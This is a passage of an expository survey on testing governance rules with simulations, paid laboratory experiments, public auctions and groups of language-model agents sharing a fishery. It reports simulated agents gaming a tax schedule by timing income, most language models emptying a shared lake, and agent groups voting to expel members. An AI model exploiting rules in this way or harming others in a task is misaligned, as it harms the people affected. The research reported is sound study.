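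Dealers in the simulation stayed profitable after the change. In reality, GAO found that the revenues of Nasdaq's market makers fell by over 70 per cent between 2000 and 2004, though falling share prices and electronic competition contributed. The model was more successful at describing incentives than at quantifying results. Regulators have remained interested in the method. Collver (2017), in *An application of agent-based modeling to market structure policy*, used it at the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a trial of larger price steps and its effect on market makers' profits.

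### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised an objection that applies to any model fitted to past behaviour. People choose how to behave partly in response to the rules, so when a government changes the rules, behaviour observed under the old ones stops being a reliable guide. Let *b*(*R*) be how people behave under rule *R*, and let *O*(*R*, *b*) be the outcome when rule *R* meets behaviour *b*. A model whose agents follow fixed habits learned under the old rule *R*₀ calculates

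*O*(*R*₁, *b*(*R*₀))

for the new rule *R*₁, but a real society will produce *O*(*R*₁, *b*(*R*₁)).

Suppose a worker earns 150 and pays 20 per cent tax on everything above 100, which comes to 10. If the government raises the rate to 60 per cent, a model whose agents have fixed habits predicts revenue of 30. But if the worker responds by working less and earning only 110, the government collects 6, less than before.

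Outkin writes that traders can invalidate a forecast after a rule change by finding unforeseen strategies, moving to a different market, pressuring the regulator or setting up their own trading venues. Several of these happened on Nasdaq. GAO reports that large investors split their orders into smaller lots and used electronic trading and alternative venues more. Darley and Outkin had included learning agents partly to discover strategies that real dealers had not yet tried, but agents in a model of one exchange cannot move to another.

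Reinforcement learning partly solves this problem. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. An experimenter can train the agents afresh under each new rule, so that they behave in response to that rule. At the same time, a second program can learn which rule gives the best results once the agents have adapted to it.

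### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020) applied this approach to income tax. Its simulated economy is a grid on which a few agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The agents differ in skill, so some earn much more from building than others. Work also takes effort. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax period, and the program divides the revenue equally among the agents.

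Two learning loops run together. In the inner loop, each agent learns to gather, trade and build in ways that maximize its satisfaction from money minus the effort of working. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts tax rates to raise a measure of social welfare. Each loop disturbs the other, because a tax that worked well may work badly once the agents find a way round it. To keep the learning stable, the researchers first trained the agents without taxes and then introduced taxes gradually.

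One of the welfare measures multiplies productivity, the agents' total income, by equality. For *N* agents, equality is

1 − *G* · *N*/(*N* − 1),

where *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. The result is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one agent has everything.

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In its simplest form, for a government that wants as much revenue as possible from the highest earners, the best top rate is

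1 / (1 + *a* · *e*),

where *a* describes how incomes are spread at the top and *e* is the elasticity, a measure of how strongly reported income responds when people keep more of it. With *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.25 the rate is 73 per cent, and with *e* = 0.5 it is 57 per cent. The formula is clear about what it needs, but economists have to estimate the elasticity from behaviour under existing taxes, and it may change under new ones.

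Compared with an economy without taxes, the learned schedule raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two rose by roughly 31 per cent. Its top rate was on average higher than in the Saez schedule and a simulated US federal schedule. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* made the comparison fairer by giving the Saez formula whichever elasticity worked best. With four agents, the learned tax still beat it by over 12 per cent on equality times productivity, and by over 8 per cent on a utilitarian measure that adds up the agents' welfare. With ten agents, the advantages were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

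Those smaller margins are a reason for caution about applying the results to economies with millions of people. In one layout, the learned tax was not significantly better than the US federal schedule on equality multiplied by productivity. The best schedule also differed between simulated economies, so the work produced a method for finding taxes rather than a specific tax that a government could adopt.

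The agents also learned to avoid tax without being programmed to. Some alternated between periods of high and low income, which lowered their average tax rate. Agents with fixed habits would not have found this loophole, which exists wherever the rate on additional income falls as income rises. If the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 and 10 per cent above that, an agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 50.

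Zheng and colleagues also tried a learned tax schedule on paid online workers in a simplified version of the game. With people in place of agents, the learned schedule lost its clear lead over the Saez schedule on the main measure, the balance of equality and productivity, and the two scored similarly. It did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up that applied the framework to pandemic policy, describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for real use. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and also beat the Saez formula, but only in simulation.

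### Learned rules that people could vote on

The AI Economist's researchers had to choose a measure of welfare for its planner. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues, 2022) used people's votes instead. The DeepMind team used a game in which four players start with unequal sums and decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players.

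An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. One player starts with 10 coins and pays in 5, while three others start with 4 each and pay in all of them. The fund of 17 coins grows by 60 per cent to 27.2. An equal split gives everyone 6.8. A split in proportion to coins paid in gives the rich player 8 and the others 6.4 each. A split in proportion to the fraction of their starting coins that players paid in gives the rich player about 3.9 and the others about 7.8 each.

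The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to play and vote as those people had. They then used reinforcement learning to find a redistribution rule that would win the votes of these simulated players. New groups of people played for real money under the learned rule and under a rival, then voted on which they preferred. The learned rule reduced the initial inequality and gave little back to players who contributed little relative to their means. It won a majority of votes against standard rules, such as an equal split, and against rules that human players had designed.

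The simulated players used by Koster and colleagues are open to the Lucas critique because they copy how people behaved under earlier rules. Koster and colleagues dealt with this weakness by testing the finished rule on people, who could respond in ways the networks had not. Those tests are much stronger evidence than a good score in simulation, at least for strangers playing a short game. Agents in the AI Economist adapt to each tax, but they pursue goals that its researchers invented.

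A majority vote can also be a poor measure of welfare. If three of four players start poor, they may vote for a rule that takes heavily from the fourth, even if it is unfair. The game limits this somewhat, because a rich player who gets nothing back will stop contributing and the fund will shrink.

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* study, Koster and a partly different team turned to a common-pool resource. In each round, a planner hands out resources from a shared pool, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return with interest. If too few players return enough, the pool runs dry. The researchers again trained networks to imitate human players, but this time the planner learned to maximise the players' total gains.

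The planner learned to be more generous when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had kept too much. With human players, this produced larger gains than equal handouts or a simple rule of rewarding those who reciprocated, and it spread the gains fairly evenly. The researchers then studied the planner's behavior and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. It worked about as well, and the players liked it better. Having an understandable rule matters for real institutions because voters and courts may reasonably refuse one that only a neural network can apply.

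### Loopholes, tipping points and goals

Trained agents are good at finding loopholes because they try many actions and repeat the ones that earn rewards. Modellers use similar agents to look for ways of manipulating betting markets, which futarchy would depend on. But the agents can find only loopholes that the program allows. For example, simulated taxpayers in the AI Economist could change when they earned their income, but they could not emigrate or lobby for an exemption.

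Agent-based models also show how a small difference can change what a whole group does. Miller and Page describe a hundred bees that each join an attack once enough others have, a case they adapted from models of human riots. In one hive, every bee needs to see more than fifty attackers, so a first wave of fifty sets off no others, while a wave of fifty-one sets off the whole hive. In another, one bee needs to see one attacker, the next needs two, and so on up to a hundred, so a single attacker is enough to set off the whole hive. The average threshold is 50.5 in both hives. Similarly, a council that knew only how willing its residents were on average to break a new rule would have little idea whether the rule would hold.

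The modeller cannot learn what people want from either kind of result. An agent that responds only to money and effort will never reject a tax as insulting, or keep to a quota out of loyalty to its neighbours. The choice of welfare measure matters just as much. If welfare is measured as equality times productivity, an economy with equality of 0.8 and an income of 100 scores the same as one with equality of 0.4 and an income of 200, though many people would strongly prefer one to the other. More runs cannot settle which is better. Under futarchy, voters would choose the measure, whereas in most of these models the programmer chooses it before the first run.

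## Laboratory experiments with paid human participants

Unlike simulated agents, whose preferences are set by a programmer, human participants arrive with preferences that the experimenter cannot observe, so it is hard to tell whether a rule has served them well. Economists deal with this by paying participants in a way that gives them known preferences for an hour or two. The experimenter can then calculate the best result the group could reach and measure how close each rule brings the group to it.

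### Paying people to want something

Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called this method induced value. Vernon Smith had been running markets with students for twenty years by then, and he later shared a Nobel prize for the work. The commodity in such a market is worthless. The experimenter promises each buyer a sum of money *R*(*q*) for acquiring *q* units, and the buyer keeps the rest after paying the sellers. Each seller has a cost per unit and keeps the difference between the price and the cost. Smith remarks that without the promise, a participant would have no more reason to buy than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares with no claim on the company's earnings.

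Suppose four buyers value one unit each at £10, £8, £6 and £4, and four sellers have costs of £3, £5, £7 and £9. The group earns the most it can, £10, when the buyers at £10 and £8 trade with the sellers at £3 and £5. Any price between £6 and £7 produces exactly these trades. If the £10 buyer instead trades with the £7 seller, the £8 buyer with the £5 seller and the £6 buyer with the £3 seller, there are more sales but the group earns only £9, so the market is 90 per cent efficient. Nobody could calculate this for a real street market, because nobody knows what the goods are worth to each shopper.

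Smith saw three ways the payments might fail to control what people want. Deciding takes effort, which can outweigh a small reward. Some participants enjoy the game for its own sake. Others care what the rest of the group earns. In a market experiment, higher pay and secrecy about other people's earnings largely solve these problems. But experiments on sharing and punishment study how people treat each other, so the experimenter knows which outcome yields the most money but not which one the participants prefer.

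Laboratory results are useful for governance only if people behave in the laboratory roughly as they do elsewhere. In 1982 Smith stated this assumption as a precept called parallelism, which holds that what experimenters learn about people and institutions in the laboratory also applies outside it wherever the relevant conditions are similar. Astronomers assume something comparable when they apply physics tested on Earth to distant stars, though they have much more evidence for it. Healy, an economist who teaches Smith's papers, calls the precept "presumed parallelism" in his lecture notes. It is difficult to apply because researchers often learn which conditions were relevant only when a result fails to carry over.

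### The continuous double auction

In a continuous double auction, buyers can call out bids, sellers can call out asking prices, and anyone can accept the best offer, all at any time. Stock exchanges use versions of this mechanism. Smith ran it with students who knew only their own values or costs. In the first market he reported, theory predicted a price of $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first trading period and $2.03 in the fifth. According to Econlib, Smith had doubted that such an artificial market would settle quickly, and the result stunned him. Economists have since repeated the experiment many times with cash payments, and their traders usually capture well over 90 per cent of the available gains.

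The result surprised other economists too, because textbooks explained competitive prices by assuming many well-informed traders, while Smith's market had a couple of dozen people who knew almost nothing about each other. The experiment has become a standard benchmark, and researchers now run it with language-model agents as well.

The same mechanism can also fail badly. In 1988 Smith, Suchanek and Williams had people trade a share that they could resell and that paid dividends for a fixed number of periods, often fifteen. Everyone could work out what the remaining dividends were worth, yet in most sessions the price rose far above that value and then crashed. The trading rules were similar to those in the earlier experiments, but the chance to resell gave people a reason to bet on what others would pay. Designers of betting markets have to take both findings into account.

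### Talk, fines and a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested rules for a common-pool resource. Political theorists had often assumed that people keep costly promises only if an outside authority enforces them. The experiments compared talk alone, fines alone, and talk combined with fines.

Eight players received tokens in every round, ten each in some sessions and 25 in others, and divided them between two markets. A token in the first market always earned the same amount. A token in the second market, the shared resource, earned less as the group put more tokens there. With the payoffs that the experimenters chose, if the group puts *X* tokens in the shared resource, its gain over keeping every token in the safe market is proportional to

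*X* · (72 − *X*).

The gain is greatest at 36 tokens and disappears at 72. But a player profits from adding a little more as long as *X* plus that player's own tokens in the resource is less than 72. Eight players who think only of their own earnings will therefore put in 8 tokens each, 64 in total, and the group will get about 40 per cent of the maximum possible gain.

Groups with ten tokens per person came close to this prediction when they could not talk, earning 37 per cent of the maximum. Groups with 25 tokens per person earned −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better by leaving the resource alone. In both cases, people put in more until the return collapsed, then put in less, so the totals repeatedly rose and fell. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reviews what happened when the experimenters changed the rules for the 25-token groups. The final figure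 for groups with their own fines comes from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009).

| Rule (25 tokens each) | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | – |
| Fines without discussion | 39% | The improvement disappears |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group agrees on its own limits and fines | 93% | 90% |

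Game theory predicted that none of these changes would matter, because nothing forces a player to keep a promise and nobody gains by paying to fine someone else. Players who met face to face still mostly kept their agreements, although they made their decisions in private. With ten tokens each, they broke their word on only 19 of 368 occasions and earned nearly the maximum possible. When the total showed that somebody had cheated, a complaint such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to stop it.

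Players also paid fees of 5 to 20 cents to fine each other 10 to 80 cents, and did so more often when the fee was low. They punished too much, and without a prior discussion, the cost of punishing cancelled the group's gains. Some players who had been fined retaliated against those who took little from the resource, whom they suspected of fining them.

The 93 per cent is harder to interpret than the other figures. It comes from players who already knew the game, and only four of the six groups adopted an agreement. The other two got 56 per cent and broke their informal plans 42 per cent of the time. The agreement may have led to the higher figure, or groups that could reach one might have cooperated anyway.

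An experiment avoids this problem if the researchers decide who gets a vote. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee studied 40 groups under four versions of a conservation rule in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*. Cooperation was strongest when the group had voted on the rule and could enforce it, and these groups went on cooperating after enforcement ended. Cooperation was weakest when the experimenter imposed the rule and players could enforce it. A government that copied only the fines from a successful village might therefore get the weakest cooperation of the four.

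The benefit of fines also depends on the resource. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Ostrom and others (2010) studied a resource that regrows. Five players move figures around a screen to collect tokens worth two cents each. New tokens appear faster where some remain nearby, so a group that holds back can collect about 665 in four minutes, while one that rushes gets little more than the 210 on the screen at the start. Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another emptied the screen in about 90 seconds. Fines alone did not improve the harvest, but talking did. After the talking stopped, groups that had only talked kept most of the benefit, while groups that had also used fines lost it.

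A player who is fined can tell that somebody is angry, but not how long to wait or which corner to leave alone. Groups settled those questions in the chat, often by agreeing that nobody would harvest for a set time. Players who could not talk also told Janssen that they held back from punishing because they feared retaliation. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar result for a shared resource with more realistic, nonlinear payoffs, where informal agreements helped and punishment added nothing. Talk therefore helped in all these settings, while fines helped only in the simple game.

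### When people can choose their rules

In most experiments, participants must accept the mechanism the experimenter imposes. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose. In each of 30 rounds, twelve players first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Each then decided how much of 20 tokens to pay into that group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, so in a group of twelve, contributors got back 0.13 of each token they paid in. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one of these to give another member one token or take three away.

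At first only 37 per cent of the players chose the group with sanctions. By the last round 93 per cent did, and they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the group without sanctions. They also earned more, 51.4 tokens compared with 41.9. Before round five, however, members of the group with sanctions earned less on average, 36.7 tokens compared with 42.6, because building up cooperation took a lot of costly punishment. Stopping too early would have favoured the wrong rule, as with the quotas on the simulated lake.

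The original experiment had only 84 participants at one laboratory. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European countries, using the original software and instructions. The researchers set three criteria in advance: by the last round, most players should choose the group with sanctions, and its members should contribute more and earn more. Five laboratories met all three. In Oxford only 64 per cent chose sanctions at the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Still, the sanctioning groups did better on average at every laboratory.

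This strongly supports the result among European volunteers playing with these particular prices. Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that the prices are rather arbitrary and that nobody knows how expensive punishment could become before people abandoned it. The pandemic also prevented the sessions they had planned in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. An earlier experiment suggests those sessions might have mattered a good deal.

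### One rule in sixteen places

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in sixteen participant pools, from Boston to Chengdu. The students were similar in age, mostly middle class, and usually strangers. They played on computers in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each member had 20 tokens per round, and every token paid into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A selfish player would pay in nothing and keep 20, but if everyone paid in everything, each would earn 32.

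In the second version of the game, members saw what the others had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten penalty points. Each point cost the member who assigned it one token and cost the target three. Nobody learned who had punished them.

| Place | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
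| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen pools, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five it made no significant difference. Similar earlier experiments in the United States and western Europe had always found an increase, so researchers had some reason to think that punishment had this effect on people in general.

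Students everywhere punished those who contributed less than they did, and to a fairly similar degree. The pools differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which falls on people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, but in some pools students punished generous members as hard as they punished free riders. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its members contributed (the rank correlation was −0.90). Among individual groups, one extra point of average punishment for free riders was associated with contributions about half a token higher, while an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower. Adjusting for differences between pools reduces the second figure to 1.3.

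Revenge probably explains much of this. Students who had just lost tokens could not see who was responsible, but they could guess that it was one of the high contributors. In most pools, students punished cooperators more after being punished themselves. Other motives are possible, including resentment of people who make everyone else look stingy. A low contributor in such a group has little reason to contribute more, because doing so may attract punishment too.

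Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This evidence is weaker than the experimental results because the researchers could assign students to rules but not to countries, and countries with a weak rule of law differ from the rest in many other ways. A few dozen students at one university also may not represent the rest of their country.

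None of this would have been apparent from the game without punishment. In that version, Melbourne's students contributed the least of all sixteen pools, and Muscat's contributed slightly more than Boston's. A designer who chose places for the new rule by how cooperative people already were would have picked Muscat ahead of Melbourne, where contributions almost tripled under the rule. A claim that punishment raises cooperation should therefore specify the population.

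Some mechanisms depend more than others on the people who use them. In 1993 Gode and Sunder filled a double auction with programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly all of the possible gains from trade. Those gains evidently came mostly from the auction's rules, so replacing one set of traders with another changes little. A system of sanctions depends much more on its users, who decide whom to punish and why. Voting rules, juries and citizens' assemblies are probably more like sanctions than the auction in this respect.

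### Three public auctions

Governments have adopted few sanctioning systems from laboratory experiments, but they have used experiments to help design or assess auctions. How those auctions later performed helps us check how reliable laboratory experiments are.

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began holding yearly auctions of permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Power companies could also offer their own permits for sale in the auction. The rules matched the seller who asked the lowest price with the highest bidder, who paid that seller the full bid. Suppose buyers bid $300, $250 and $200, and sellers ask $100, $150 and $220. The seller who asks $150 gets $250, but could get $300 by asking $90. Every seller therefore has a reason to ask for less than the permit is worth, and buyers have a reason to bid less too, because they pay what they bid.

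Timothy Cason identified this flaw in theory and in experiments. In *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism* (1996), Cason and Charles Plott compared the mechanism with an auction in which all trades take place at a single price. Participants had the same induced values and costs under both rules. The EPA's rules led to lower prices, wasted more of the gains from trade and responded poorly to changes in the underlying values. The experimenters could tell that a low price was wrong because they had set those values, whereas an observer of the real auction could not rule out that companies might have found cheap ways to cut emissions.

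The flaw mattered less in practice. Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey found in *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (1998) that private sellers offered few permits in the auction's early years, usually at prices too high to sell. Nearly all the permits sold there came from the EPA's reserve. Companies traded with each other through brokers instead, and auction prices soon matched prices in that market. The experiments had correctly described how people behave under the auction's rules, but laboratory sellers, like the traders in the Nasdaq model, could not trade elsewhere.

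Experimenters were involved earlier in the sale of American radio licences, which began in July 1994. The main theoretical difficulty was that licences can be worth more together than apart. A telephone company, for example, may want the Philadelphia licence only if it also gets the one for New York. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling all the licences at once over many rounds, with every licence open to new bids until bidding stopped on all of them. At the California Institute of Technology, Plott and colleagues tested versions of the rules with student bidders for whom some combinations were worth extra. The trials strengthened the case for a simultaneous sale.

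The philosopher Francesco Guala studied this work in *Building Economic Machines* (2001). In his account, the experiments showed that one package of rules performed well, but not what each rule contributed, because the rules interact and changing one can spoil the effect of another. The regulator could also make the real setting resemble the laboratory by installing the tested rules and similar software, whereas researchers normally have to argue that the two are already alike. Few governance mechanisms allow this to the same degree. A council, for example, can copy the voting procedure from an experiment but not the participants or the stakes.

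The first sale raised $617 million for ten national licences, and nearly identical licences sold for nearly identical prices, as the designers had hoped. Tactical bidding surprised the regulator, but a more serious failure came in 1996, when it reserved some licences for small businesses and let them pay in instalments. One company, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion and then went bankrupt, and lawsuits left the airwaves idle for years. The bidding format was much the same as before, but instalments let a company bid high and default if the licences lost value. Students in an experiment don't face that temptation, because they take the day's earnings home in cash.

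The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a group of north-eastern American states that limits carbon dioxide from power stations, commissioned experiments before it sold any permits. Charles Holt and colleagues compared sealed bids with a "clock" auction, in which the price rises step by step while bidders state how many permits they want. They let some participants talk to each other, to see how easily bidders could collude. The clock auction raised less money whether or not participants talked, apparently because bidders needed to coordinate only on quantities and could watch each other do it. In 2007 the team recommended sealed bids with a single price for all winners, a minimum price and a limit on how much one bidder could buy.

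The states adopted these features. Their first auction, in September 2008, sold all its permits at $3.07, against a minimum of $1.86. Demand then fell as cheap natural gas replaced coal and the recession reduced electricity use. From 2010 to 2012 the auctions mostly closed at the minimum price with permits left over. That minimum kept the permits from becoming almost worthless until the states cut the overall limit by 45 per cent in 2014. The states used the experiments to help choose a sound way to sell permits, but could not have used them to decide how many to sell.

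### Do laboratory results generalise?

Steven Levitt and John List made the best-known case for doubt in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007). They write a person's satisfaction from an action *a* as

*U*(*a*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *W* is the value of the money and *M* is the moral satisfaction or discomfort that the action brings. The moral part depends on the stakes *v*, the social norms *n* and the degree of scrutiny *s*. In a laboratory the stakes are usually small, a professor records every choice, and the participants are people who volunteered. All of this may make them behave better than they would elsewhere.

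List compared how sports-card dealers behaved in an experiment and in a real market. In the experiment, dealers who received a generous offer responded with a better card, as though returning a favour. List then sent buyers to a real card show, where the dealers did not know they were being studied. Local dealers, who might see the customer again, still gave somewhat better cards for more money. Dealers from out of town hardly did so when the buyer had no way to check the quality. Concern for reputation would explain this pattern better than kindness.

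In his reply, *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011), Colin Camerer reanalyses List's data and finds that the difference between behaviour in the laboratory and at the card show is statistically weak where the two settings are most alike. He also reviews other studies that measured similar behaviour in both the laboratory and the field, and finds few clear cases in which laboratory results were misleading. He argues that experiments test general theories about how behaviour depends on conditions, so no setting outside the laboratory deserves special status as the one they must predict.

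That argument works well for a scientist, but a government that wants to adopt a mechanism has a particular setting in mind. Camerer's review is more useful to it, although agreement across many studies does not guarantee agreement in the next one. Levitt and List's formula also suggests being most careful with decisions that involve strong moral feelings. Scrutiny should not much change how people bid for a permit, but it may matter more when they can fine a neighbour. A student who will never see the other participants again may be far more or far less willing to fine them than a fisher would be to fine people who share his harbour.

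Experimenters can reduce this gap by taking the game to the people concerned. Ostrom describes experiments that Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran in Colombian schoolhouses with over 200 villagers who depend on local forests. Their decisions about how much to harvest, with and without discussion, broadly resembled those of students. In five other villages, the experimenters replaced discussion with an official limit, a penalty and a one in sixteen chance of inspection, a realistic rate for a poor rural area. These villagers harvested more in the game than those who had only talked, even though the limit was the best level for the group.

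Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt compared how people who fish a lake in north-eastern Brazil behaved in a game with how they fished. Those who contributed more in the game used nets with wider mesh at work, which let young fish escape. This is good evidence that the game measures real differences between individuals, but the study did not test whether a new rule would change what they do on the lake.

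Ostrom uses 229 irrigation systems in Nepal to examine the effect of rules over many years. Farmers who run their own canals meet regularly, make agreements, appoint monitors and punish offenders, much like the most successful laboratory groups. Their canals are in better repair than government-run ones, deliver more water to the far end and produce more rice, even after allowing for differences in the environment. However, nobody randomly assigned the canals to farmers or officials. If farmers kept control mainly where they already got on well, the comparison overstates how much self-government would help a village that newly adopted it.

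## Controlled experiments on groups of language-model agents

A researcher can assign any institution to a group of language-model agents, whereas nobody could choose at random which of Nepal's canals were run by farmers and which by officials. In each round, a program sends every agent a text describing its role, the rules, recent events and the actions it can take. The model replies, and the program turns the reply into an action such as a catch, a bid or a vote. To compare two mechanisms, the researcher changes one rule and keeps the model, the instructions and the world the same. Each version is run several times because a model can answer the same text differently.

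Most of these studies run each model five to ten times per condition, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Running one model more times also reveals little about how another model would behave, so the more informative studies repeat the whole comparison with several models.

### A lake that most models emptied

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a test that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models of the time took more and soon exhausted the lake, and even the best one sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, as people had in the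 experiments by Ostrom and Janssen.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, a September 2026 study by Gregory Rehm that uses a similar lake, GPT-5.4 Mini preserved the fish in all five runs without any government, while Claude Haiku 4.5 still emptied the lake every time. The fishery remains popular because a researcher can add an institution to it without changing anything about the fish.

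### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections. Eight agents fish for up to six rounds, and the stock multiplies by a random factor between one and three after each harvest. Four of the agents are candidates, each assigned an attitude to others: altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. The candidates write plans for the lake and the other four agents vote. Everyone sees the winner's plan before choosing a catch, but nobody has to follow it.

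Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more fish than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. They also caught 17 per cent more than groups with a permanent leader. The results for GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful show where the advantage over permanent leaders comes from.

| Leadership (GPT-4o, eight agents) | Total catch | Rounds survived |
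|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Elections did better on average than permanent leadership because voters avoided the worst leaders, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But a permanent prosocial leader did better than elections. Voters could only choose from the candidates they had, and when three of the four were self-interested and the instructions allowed lying, elected groups caught 122 tonnes, hardly more than groups without a leader.

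The elected and leaderless groups also differ in more than whether they have a leader. Leaderless groups contain only neutral agents, whereas every elected group includes at least one prosocial candidate who fishes too. The leader also sees each agent's catch and reports on it to the others. Some of the 55 per cent may therefore come from prosocial agents or better information, and a fairer test would give the leaderless groups both.

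### Agents that write their own laws

In the elected groups, the researchers supplied the institution. Rehm let the agents write it. If *S*ₜ is the stock before the harvest in round *t*, *H*ₜ is the group's total catch and *C*ₜ₊₁ is the lake's capacity in the next round, then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2 · max(0, *S*ₜ − *H*ₜ)).

The five agents each need 7 units of fish a round, or 35 in total. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and starves if they don't cover the shortfall. The game lasts twelve rounds at most.

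After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set fines, move savings between members and a common treasury, or expel a member. The simulator first tries the law on a copy of the world. If the law breaks the rules of the game, for example by creating resources out of nothing, the agent that proposed it gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it. All the agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically, exactly as written, in every later round until the agents repeal it, so nobody has to interpret it.

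Rehm compared groups with and without this power at three levels of scarcity, using eight models and five runs of each. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch (need: 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
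| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, groups succeeded in 30 of 40 runs with self-rule and 21 of 40 without it. Each run with laws was paired with a run without them that used the same model and random seed. The outcomes differed in 15 pairs, and the group with laws did better in 12 of them. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. But the study made six such comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 per cent. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

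Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed only four agents, so a group has to remove somebody or find food elsewhere. The success measure counts starvation but not expulsions. Among the groups with laws, the only one that succeeded passed a bill removing four of its five members, including the bill's author, although removing one would have been enough.

Two changes helped. Eleven of 40 groups succeeded when the models could reason at length before answering, and 11 of 40 succeeded when the treasury started with 100 units. But the groups succeeded in different ways, which a designer who looked only at the score would miss. All the successful groups that reasoned at length had expelled members, while ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five members because they passed laws to share out the reserve. The 100 units were plenty, since the shortfall is only 7 units a round if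 the lake stays full.

Giving one agent, the dictator, the power to make laws without a vote raised the success rate to 15 per cent, though this increase could also be due to chance. All six of these successes came from groups of Qwen 3.5 122B or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. With the other six models, no group under a dictator lasted all twelve rounds without an agent starving.

### What voters see on the ballot

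In the main runs, the agents made 2,171 proposals, about one in six of which would have expelled a member immediately. The preview named whoever would be removed. Only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposals to limit catches. Other proposals would remove members only under a condition, such as the stock falling below a certain level. If the condition was not yet met, the trial run removed nobody, so the ballot did not show a removal. These proposals passed more than four times as often as those for immediate removal.

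Those laws might have been better in other ways, so Rehm tested the ballot separately. He took a conservation law that agents had passed in one of the games and changed when its removal clause would take effect. The law received 8 per cent of votes when the clause applied immediately, so that the preview showed which member would be removed, and 55 per cent when it applied in a later round. A control version raised a member's catch limit instead of removing the member. Compared with this harmless version, removal reduced support by 52 percentage points when it was immediate and by only 8 when it was deferred.

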